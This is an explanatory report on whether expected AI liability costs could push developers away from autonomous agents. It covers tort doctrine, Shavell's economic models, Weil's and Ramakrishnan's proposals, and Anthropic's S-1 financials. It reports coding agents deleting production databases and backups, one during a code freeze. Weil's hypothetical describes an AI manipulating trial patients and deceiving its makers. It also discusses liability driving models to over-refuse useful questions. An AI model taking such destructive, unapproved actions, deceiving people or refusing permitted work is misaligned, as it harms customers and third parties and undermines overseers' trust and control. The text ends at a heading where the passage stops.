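# Expected AI liability costs compared with the commercial value of autonomous agents

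## The question and the legal and financial terms it needs

AI liability is the legal responsibility of those who build, sell and use artificial intelligence for the harm their systems cause. Developers now sell agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world, without a person approving each one. A tool-like system only answers or proposes, and leaves each action to a person. Agents bring in money that tool-like systems would not, but they can also cause harm through actions no person approved. The question is whether a developer's expected liability costs could ever be high enough to make it build a tool-like system instead. Those costs might only lead it to build a more guarded agent, with narrower permissions, required confirmations, isolation or monitoring.

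### One deletion, two systems

Suppose an engineer at a small company that sells booking software to car-rental firms asks an AI system to fix a fault. If the system is an assistant, it suggests a command that would delete the database holding the rental firms' bookings, and the bookings are lost only if the engineer runs it. If the system is an agent with write access, meaning it has the credentials to change or erase data, it runs the command itself and causes the same loss.

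In the first version, the engineer took the last step by running the command. The rental firms will blame the software company, which will struggle to pass the loss up to the developer, because the developer can answer that a professional had the chance to read the command before running it. In the second version, no person took the last step, so anyone looking for a cause has to go back to earlier choices: how the developer trained the model, what the agent's vendor let it do unasked, who handed over the credentials, and why the cloud host let one command reach the backups.

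The second version has happened. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the founder of PocketOS reported that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder held the vendors responsible, but Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that online opinion went against him. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production at all. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software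 company’s database*, described an earlier case in which an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

A developer can be liable even when a human makes the decision. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. So the tool-like version already carries some liability, and autonomy adds to it.

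### From the harm to a claim

The rental firms have a contract with the software company and can sue under it. They have no contract with the developer, so to sue it they need a tort, a civil wrong other than a breach of contract for which the injured party can claim damages. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that under American tort law a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if it has no contract with them. A complete outsider, such as a firm whose servers an agent breaks into, relies on the same duty.

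Someone harmed by an AI agent can usually sue several parties. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists the developer who trained the model, the vendor who packaged it as an agent, the deployer (the business that put it to work) and the employee who launched it. The agent itself cannot be sued because software is not a legal person; the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the harm happens during testing, an outside testing firm may also be a defendant, but there is no careless customer to blame. Legal experts quoted in a *New York Times* report in The Indian Express regard such cases as among the clearer ones against a developer. A contract can shift costs between developer and deployer, but it does not bind anyone who didn't sign it.

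What the claimant must then prove depends on the standard of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives its four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm to the claimant, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Most of the argument is over breach. Courts look at whether the defendant broke a safety statute or fell short of industry practice. They also use a rule of thumb, the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is negligent if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm's expected cost. If a confirmation step before every deletion would cost a vendor $1,000 a year, and omitting it creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected harm is $4,000 a year and the omission is negligent under this test. With agents, much of a precaution's cost is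 the value of the autonomy it takes away, so the commercial value of autonomy can also count in the legal test, as a reason for having omitted the precaution.

Causation is the other element that is hard to prove. Even a well-trained agent sometimes fails, so the claimant may be unable to show that better training would have saved the database. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. A $200,000 loss with a 30 percent probability of causation would then yield $60,000, whereas without a rule like this the victim may get nothing.

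Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove harm and causation. One form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives among houses, and could conceivably cover frontier AI. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category and usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

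Products liability is the more likely route. According to Herbosch, the claimant must show that the system is a product, that the defendant sold it, and that a defect in it, unaltered since the sale, caused the damage. Although this liability is called "strict", it does not always apply without fault. It does for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor. But most bad AI outputs come from training, and Herbosch expects courts to treat those as design defects. For these, the claimant generally has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the system safer, which is close to proving negligence. A third kind of claim, failure to warn, also depends on what the developer knew or should have known.

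A claimant who wins gets compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. Some also get punitive damages, which a court awards on top of this to punish and deter. Punitive damages can exceed the compensation. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) cites a 2025 Miami verdict over Tesla's Autopilot in which they did.

The rental firms face a more basic obstacle, because bookings that never took place are a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for such losses, and products liability consistently does. Most of the claim may therefore depend on whether erased data counts as damaged property. A current case is testing how far purely financial claims can go, though it involves no agent. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* describes how the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI to recover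 what it had spent dealing with meritless court filings that somebody had written with ChatGPT's help.

### Judgments, settlements, premiums and fines

A judgment is a court's order to pay. Most viable tort claims never reach one because both sides prefer to settle. A settlement is an agreed payment that ends the case, usually without any finding of fault. It therefore shows what one defendant would pay to end one case, but sets no rule for later cases. A final judgment can come years after the case is filed.

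An insurance premium is a fixed price that a developer pays in advance so that the insurer covers later judgments and settlements, up to a maximum called the policy limit. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could steer companies more reliably than the speculative prospect of a lawsuit. A developer's total costs should include the premium and whatever the policy doesn't cover, but not the covered judgments, because that would count the same harm twice.

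A regulatory fine goes to the state, compensates nobody, and can be imposed for breaking a rule even if no harm resulted. Fines are still a possible cost of agents, but they need to be counted separately because their size depends more on the statute and the regulator than on anyone's loss.

### What American courts have not settled

The stricter regime applies only if an agent is a product rather than a service. Products were traditionally tangible things. Courts judge service providers under negligence, and a developer that runs an agent on its own servers for a fee looks much like a service provider. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most common answer for software was "not a product", unless it was part of a physical one. In 2025, Herbosch thought courts would probably classify agents as products.

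The best-known ruling so far, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide brought the case, and a federal court in Florida let product claims go ahead in May 2025. Commentators disagree about what the court decided. Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, reads the order as treating the chatbot's design features as a product and its ideas and expressions as a service, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, which left the disagreement unresolved. OpenAI has meanwhile called ChatGPT a "software based service" in coordinated California cases (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In October 2026 it argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot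 be a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). That dispute was still going in late November, when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints as well (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

Chatbot rulings may apply only partly to agents. Chatbot makers have two further defences, both concerning words: the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A developer would find it harder to describe deleting a database as speech, so it could have fewer defences for an agent than for a chatbot, whatever courts decide about products.

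The second open question is whether anyone is at fault when nobody intended the act. Negligence does not require intent, but it does require that the harm was foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Indian Express, thinks a negligence case could be hard to build when a model shows a harmful behaviour for the first time, and he warns of "victims without perpetrators". Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may instead take an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert, whose proposal appears in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, would hold people responsible for known kinds of failure even if they could not predict the particular output. If courts take that approach, each publicized incident will make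 it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining harm, and the victims bear the loss. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm, so the choice between the two standards could greatly change a developer's expected liability costs even if the agent stayed the same.

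Anti-hacking statutes may not help victims recover their losses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but it covers intentional access, and a company may not have known that its agent was breaking in. Dickinson Wright describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced on 1 October 2026, as a proposal; it would expose both builders and operators to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack. Tort law also differs from state to state, so there may be no single American answer on liability for some time.

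### The extra liability against the extra profit

Expected liability is the sum, over possible harms, of each harm's probability times the amount the developer would pay for it. Developers seldom pay for all of the harm, and the fraction they do pay is the recovery share. For example, a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss, at a recovery share of 40 percent, adds $2 million to expected liability.

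The relevant comparison is between the extra liability that autonomy brings and the incremental value of autonomy, which is the profit a developer earns from agents above what it would earn selling tool-like systems instead. Comparing a developer's total liability with its total revenue would include amounts that don't depend on the choice to build agents. A developer that gave up agents would still profit from tool-like systems and still be sued over them. The suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, for example, concern systems that mostly talk. The formal decision rule is a refined version of subtracting the extra liability from the incremental value.

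An invented example, in millions of dollars a year, shows how far apart the two tests can be.

| | Tool-like system | Guarded agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 150 | 160 |
| Profit before liability | 30 | 41 | 45 |
| Expected liability | 6 | 9 | 26 |
| Profit after liability | 24 | 32 | 19 |

Moving from the tool-like system to the unguarded agent adds 15 to profit and 20 to liability, so the developer would do better with the tool. The agent looks affordable on the crude test only because its liability is about 16 percent of its revenue and well below its profit. The guarded agent is the best of the three, since it adds 11 to profit and only 3 to liability. Liability that rules out an unguarded agent may therefore still be far too small to rule out all agents.

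The profit in the tool-like column is the hardest number to find, because no company publishes what it would have earned from a product it did not sell. That profit also depends on competitors. If they keep selling agents, a developer that stops may lose customers for its other products, which would make autonomy worth more to the developer than the profit from the agents alone.

### Revenue, profit and valuation

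Revenue is what customers pay a developer, before subtracting the cost of computing, staff and everything else. AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue in any actual year so far. A developer has to cover liability from what is left after its other costs, so a company with large revenue but no profit has no surplus that year to cover it.

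Profit is therefore the measure to use when choosing between products, but a single year's profit can also mislead. A developer may lose money on agents now because it expects to earn a lot from them later, and it would then accept liability that this year's profit could not justify. Valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, reflects those expected profits, but also the company's other business and investors' optimism.

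Valuation is also an amount at one point in time, while profit and premiums are yearly flows, so comparing them requires converting one into the other. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a liability cost of $10 million a year forever has a present value of about $100 million, which makes it roughly equivalent to a one-off judgment of $100 million today.

A company also cannot pay damages directly out of its valuation. It pays from cash, insurance, and whatever it can borrow or raise by selling shares, which may be much less after a disaster it caused. A company that cannot pay a judgment in full is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid a loss bigger than everything it has.

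## What economic theory says liability can do to a choice of product

Economists treat liability as a price on harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it if prevention costs less. It can also avoid the payment by selling a different product. Courts regularly examine how carefully a company made its product, but much less often whether it should have sold a different one.

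### Care and the Hand rule

The Learned Hand test, or Hand rule, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under the test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause.

The comparison works best one precaution at a time. Suppose a vendor has already added the confirmation step described earlier. Having a person approve every command as well would cost $30,000 a year in staff time and prevent another $1,500 of expected harm. Omitting that approval is not negligent, even if someone later loses data as a result.

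In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes x + p(x)H, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and H is the harm the accident does. Some harm usually remains at that level, because preventing it would cost more than it is worth.

Herbosch argues that developers are generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards. He makes an exception for users who know the risk. A doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate can also prevent harm cheaply, but will have too little reason to do so if only the developer pays.

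### Who pays for the harm that remains

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates care from the level of activity, meaning whether and how much someone does the risky thing. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they ignore those accidents when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they drive carefully and also skip trips that are worth less to them than the expected damages.

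Selling agents is an activity in this sense. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for harm its agents cause despite that care, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when choosing between agents and tool-like systems. A negligence rule can lead it to add safeguards to its agents but has little effect on whether it builds them, while strict liability affects both decisions.

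Liability affects a seller's sales by raising prices. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of harm to pedestrians, so passengers take fewer rides. A strictly liable developer would likewise charge more for agents. Customers who gain little from autonomy would then switch to tool-like systems, which could shrink the agent business without ending it.

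The analysis changes if the victims are customers. Customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price and buy the right amount under either rule, while those who underestimate it buy too much under negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The developer might take on more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital, and in return would be protected from tort claims. The contracts could also provide for outsiders such as PocketOS's rental firms, but these firms would depend on terms that others negotiated.

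Outsiders sometimes affect the risk too, as pedestrians do by choosing how far to walk. For such accidents between strangers, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm leads both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

How much negligence liability influences the decision to build a system also depends on which of the developer's choices courts will examine. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a system. He draws a comparison with car accidents. After a car hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

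The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a court can treat releasing a model despite a large remaining risk as a failure of care, and that courts have reasoned this way before. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented the dangerous behaviour. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

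Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence law allows the broader question. But "too harmful for anyone to use" is a strict standard, and an agent that many customers use profitably would seldom meet it.

Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Ramakrishnan notes that under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous. While this limit stands, this kind of strict liability becomes harder to obtain as agents become more common. Shavell (2018) argues against the limit in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

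### The decision rule

A developer that cares only about profit builds an agent if its extra profit over the next-best product exceeds its extra expected liability. With a cap for what the developer can pay,

expected liability = the sum of p × min(r × H, A)

where p is the probability of a harm, H its size, r the recovery share and A the developer's assets, including any insurance it can draw on. The term "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in the brackets. The developer pays its share of the harm or everything it has, whichever is less. In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss, the developer expected to pay $2 million. With only $150 million in assets it would expect to pay $1.5 million, because it could not pay the full $200 million that it would owe.

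### Three products and a changing recovery share

The following figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year, with earnings stated before liability. A tool-like system earns 4 and causes no harm. A guarded agent earns 9 and causes expected harm of 2. An unguarded agent earns 10 and causes expected harm of 9. The developer is strictly liable and can pay whatever it owes, so only the recovery share varies.

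| Recovery share | Tool-like system | Guarded agent | Unguarded agent | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | Unguarded agent |
| 1/10 | 4 | 8.8 | 9.1 | Unguarded agent |
| 1/7 | 4 | 8.7 | 8.7 | The two agents tie |
| 2/3 | 4 | 7.7 | 4 | Guarded agent |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | Guarded agent |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | −12.5 | Tool and guarded agent tie |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −17 | Tool-like system |

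The unguarded agent leaves the developer 10 − 9r, where r is the recovery share. This falls below the tool-like system's 4 once r exceeds two thirds. If these were the developer's only two options, a demanding but conceivable level of liability would be enough to make it give up agents.

The guarded agent changes the result because it earns the developer 1 less than the unguarded agent but causes 7 less harm, which makes it the better choice of the two at any recovery share above one seventh. Switching from the guarded agent to the tool-like system would reduce profit by 5 and harm by 2, so the developer would benefit only if it owed more than 2.5 times the harm it causes.

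A negligence rule produces much the same result. Under the Hand rule, leaving out the guards is negligent because they cost 1 and prevent 7 in harm. A developer that adds them owes nothing for the remaining 2 in harm and keeps the full 9, so it prefers the guarded agent at any recovery share above one ninth, or above one seventh if courts charge a negligent developer only for the 7 that guards would have prevented. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may compare whole products instead. A court that did so would still find the guarded agent reasonable, since replacing it with the tool would cost 5 and prevent only 2 in harm.

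These results depend on the guards working well. If the guarded agent caused 6 of harm instead of 2, the tool would become the best choice once the recovery share passed five sixths, so full liability would be enough. In general, full liability makes the tool the best choice only if even the best-guarded agent causes more extra harm than it earns in extra profit. Whether real agents meet this condition is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between, say, an agent that edits code in an isolated copy and one that controls a live power network.

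### Harm beyond what the developer can pay

Shavell's 1986 article deals with judgment-proof injurers, who can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets, he writes, treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may also run it with too little care, because it can lose only its $100 million.

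The same cap can reverse the ranking of the three products. Suppose the unguarded agent's expected harm of $9 billion a year comes from a 1 percent yearly chance of a $900 billion disaster, and that guards would limit the disaster to $200 billion. The developer has $100 billion, so even if the law makes it liable for all the harm, it expects to pay only $1 billion a year with either agent. After liability, it expects to keep $9 billion a year from the unguarded agent, $8 billion from the guarded agent and $4 billion from the tool.

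This developer would need more than $300 billion before guarding the agent paid off. If the guards made the disaster less likely instead of less severe, about $129 billion would be enough. A company that any disaster would bankrupt still gains from making disasters less likely, but it gains from making them less severe only if the harm falls below what it can pay. The later estimates of severe and catastrophic harm cover what developers could actually pay.

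Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer better incentives than strict liability. A developer can escape negligence liability by taking reasonable care, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell's model partly supports this. Injurers begin to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, but those with very few assets still act negligently.

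An example in Ramakrishnan's article shows where that point may lie. A developer with $5 billion risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss, capped at its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $5 million |

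Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes. The figures support this only for the advanced regime. The basic regime costs the developer $60 million, counting its expected loss. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can escape liability by spending $50 million, and will do so. If courts insist on the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid costs of $60 million, so it will stay with the basic one. The comprehensive regime is preferable for society because it costs $400 million including the expected harm, compared with about $2 billion for the basic regime.

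Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Developers' care consists largely of paid staff, computing and testing, so negligence may have a smaller advantage than Ramakrishnan suggests, or none.

Insurance could in principle close the gap by making a developer pay, through premiums, for losses beyond its own assets. For the same reason, a developer has little motive to buy enough of it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would go towards losses he would not otherwise have paid. Governments can require minimum assets or compulsory insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules may improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity,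 but can also shut out companies with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it otherwise.

A developer that causes a ruinous harm can also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company in this position that is waiting for the judgment. It may gamble on risky products to try to earn enough to survive, because it has little more to lose from a second disaster.

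### Damages above the harm

A developer with plenty of money may still escape paying if the victim never learns that an agent was involved or cannot prove it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. Higher damages can correct the problem of escaping detection but not the problem of being unable to pay.

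*Punitive Damages* (1998), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, explains how courts can correct for injurers who sometimes escape liability. The court divides the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it. If a developer pays for only one harm in four, it should owe four times the loss whenever a victim wins. A $10 million loss then leads to an award of $40 million, of which $30 million is punitive. Over many cases, the developer pays, on average, for the harm it causes.

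In the three-product example, with a recovery share of one tenth, the unguarded agent is worth 0.3 more to the developer than the guarded agent. A tenfold multiplier raises the share to one, which makes the guarded agent worth 6 more than the unguarded one. The guarded agent is also still worth 3 more than the tool, because a correctly set multiplier raises the developer's average payment only to the level of the harm. The tool would become the best choice only if courts set awards at more than 2.5 times the correct level.

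The multiplier also does little for very large harms. If a $50 billion loss has a one-in-four chance of leading to payment, the formula gives an award of $200 billion. A company with $100 billion can pay only half of that, so its expected payment is $25 billion rather than $50 billion.

### Weil's proposal to charge for uninsurable risk

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes a way around this limit. Courts would treat the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. They would also award punitive damages for uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe so large that nobody could collect compensation for it. Since a court cannot charge for the catastrophe after it happens, it would charge for the risk earlier, in a case about a smaller, related harm.

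Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Compensation would cover their injuries. Weil would add a further amount because the case reveals that the developer released a system that would deceive people against the wishes of its makers and users. A more capable system with the same flaw might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

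The unguarded agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $900 billion disaster, and the developer with $100 billion could not pay $800 billion of that harm. If 200 smaller incidents occurred for every disaster, or about two a year, the proposal would require $4 billion in punitive damages for each one. The developer would then pay $8 billion a year on top of the $1 billion it already expects to lose, and the guarded agent would again be the better choice.

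If only ten incidents occur for every disaster, each has to lead to $80 billion in damages, which is most of what the company owns. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near-misses per catastrophe, but says they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten. In that case, he suggests, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

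Nobody knows which of these ratios is closer to the truth, and the proposal could change the ratio. A developer liable for $4 billion per small incident has a strong reason to prevent small incidents, but it might do so with filters that leave the underlying flaw in place. The catastrophe would then be just as likely, and there would be fewer warnings. To avoid this, courts would have to reserve the largest awards for incidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger risk. The proposal has a similar problem with Weil's patient, deceptive system, which might cause no small incidents at all.

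The other main difficulty is proof, because a court would have to estimate the probability and size of an event that has never happened. Weil acknowledges that this needs better methods and asks safety researchers to develop them. Hyperdimensional doubts that any good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk exist yet, and expects managers to ignore such extreme costs. Although charging a developer based on a rough estimate might still be better than charging nothing, the developer cannot plan around awards that depend on which expert persuades the jury, and will discount them.

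Existing law on punitive damages is also an obstacle. As Ramakrishnan notes, such awards require an evil motive or reckless indifference, so a careful developer would not normally owe them. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. An extra $4 billion for injuries worth a few million would far exceed that.

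### Benefits the developer does not capture

Full liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its agents cause, but the developer earns only part of the value they create. Ramakrishnan therefore expects strict liability to over-deter. For example, a developer gains little each time its model usefully answers a question about safe doses of a common medicine, but could pay heavily if an answer is misused, so it may train the model to refuse too often. He thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market in this way. Herbosch points out that agents improve through use, and that much of the gain comes later, to people who are not yet customers.

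Suppose, in the three-product example, that people other than the developer gain 2 from the tool-like system, 6 from the guarded agent and 15 from the unguarded one. After subtracting the harm, the products are worth 6, 13 and 16 to society as a whole. Full liability still leads the developer to choose the guarded agent, even though the unguarded one is now worth more to society, so the over-deterrence results in too many guards. Full liability would lead the developer to choose the tool only if the guarded agent's profit exceeded the tool's by less than 2, the harm the guarded agent causes.

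Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, developers will have strong reasons to keep building it even if they must pay for the harm it causes. Customers would share the cost through higher prices. Liability would slow development only once the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when he thinks society should want caution. This answers the objection for benefits that customers receive and would pay for, but not for benefits that go to people who pay nothing.

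For activities that benefit outsiders, Shavell and Weil have both recommended combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to behave. Even a heavily subsidised company would save money by refusing a coding request that someone might misuse, and a subsidy for each useful kind of behaviour would be very hard to administer. This objection is weaker for the choice between whole products, because a government could more easily pay developers for each task their agents complete than for each good answer, although it would still have to decide which tasks benefit outsiders.

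### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's other main objection applies to every kind of liability. A developer that tests its agents for dangerous behaviour creates records that victims can use to prove the agent caused their loss. The records may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators require makers of cars and chemicals to test and disclose regardless. He argues that AI developers face no comparable requirements, so fear of lawsuits has more influence on what they choose to find out.

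The recovery share determines how strong this effect is. At a share of one tenth, the unguarded agent in the example costs its developer 0.9 in liability. Suppose testing would reduce the harm from 9 to 6, but the test records would raise the share to one fifth, which would increase liability to 1.2. Society would gain 3 from the tests, while the developer would lose 0.3 and have to pay for them. If the developer already paid for all the harm it caused, the same tests would save it 3.

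Guards can have a similar drawback. Monitoring produces logs that victims can use to trace damage to the agent. If the guarded agent's recovery share were 60 percent because of its logs, and the unguarded agent's were 10 percent, the developer would keep 7.8 with the guarded agent and 9.1 with the unguarded one. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the model for anyone to run. Victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to trace the attack to such a model than to one on the developer's own logged servers, which gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release.

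Testing can also protect a developer under negligence, because a record of thorough testing helps show reasonable care. Choosing a riskier form of release counts against a developer that cannot justify it. Weil expects liability to make companies build up more safety expertise than regulations would require. That is plausible for a company that already pays for most of the harm it causes, but much less so for one that rarely pays. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem, since evidence of causation would become even more costly to the developer and evidence of recklessness could still bring punitive damages.

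Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that don't hire independent evaluators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had hired no such evaluators. In the example, such a penalty would have to cost the developer that didn't test more than 0.3 plus the price of the tests. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties can fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their systems before any harm occurs.

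## What autonomy earns, from company accounts and share prices

The invented developer in the earlier examples earned $5 billion a year more from a guarded agent than from a tool-like system. Outsiders had little way to compare that figure with a real company's until Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied to list its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, contains the first public accounts of a frontier developer with no other large business. Amendments in November added the third quarter and a price range. US rules require an outside audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not the quarterly ones, so the figures for 2025 are more reliable than those for 2026.

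### Revenue and operating result

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, nearly twelve times the year before, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. *Anthropic*, a profile by the financial research firm Sacra, gives revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

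Anthropic charges subscribers a fixed monthly price and usage-based customers for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Usage brought in $26.3 billion over the nine months, or 79 percent of revenue, and subscriptions $6.9 billion. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion from a year earlier and subscriptions by $6.5 billion. Usage therefore accounted for most of the growth in dollars, but subscriptions grew by a larger percentage, from about $0.4 billion.

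Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before any gains or losses on financing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports operating income of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over the first nine months of the year, the operating loss was $1.26 billion, or about 4 percent of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which leave out pay in shares and some large non-cash charitable contributions, show a third-quarter profit of 15 percent of revenue. The business also took in $6.6 billion more cash than it spent on operations over the nine months. On these measures, Anthropic roughly breaks even while growing very fast.

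Anthropic's run rate is much higher than its booked revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the run rate at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, whereas revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion.

### The loss on convertible notes

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, more than three times its revenue. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments account for $94.3 billion of the loss. Convertible notes are loans that later turn into shares (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). If an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares triple in value, the note is then worth $3 billion. The note counts as debt until it converts,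 so the company records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* gives $72.4 billion in revaluations for the first half, and only $8.9 billion in computing and infrastructure costs. Some press reports, such as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, therefore misdescribe the loss of about $80 billion for that period when they attribute it largely to the cost of computing in data centres.

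The mistake matters because a company that had really lost $80 billion on computing in six months might save money by giving up agents, which use a lot of computing. The revaluation doesn't show whether agents are profitable. It also doesn't reduce the company's ability to pay damages, because existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. The newsletter thezvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion.

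### Cash, commitments and the share price

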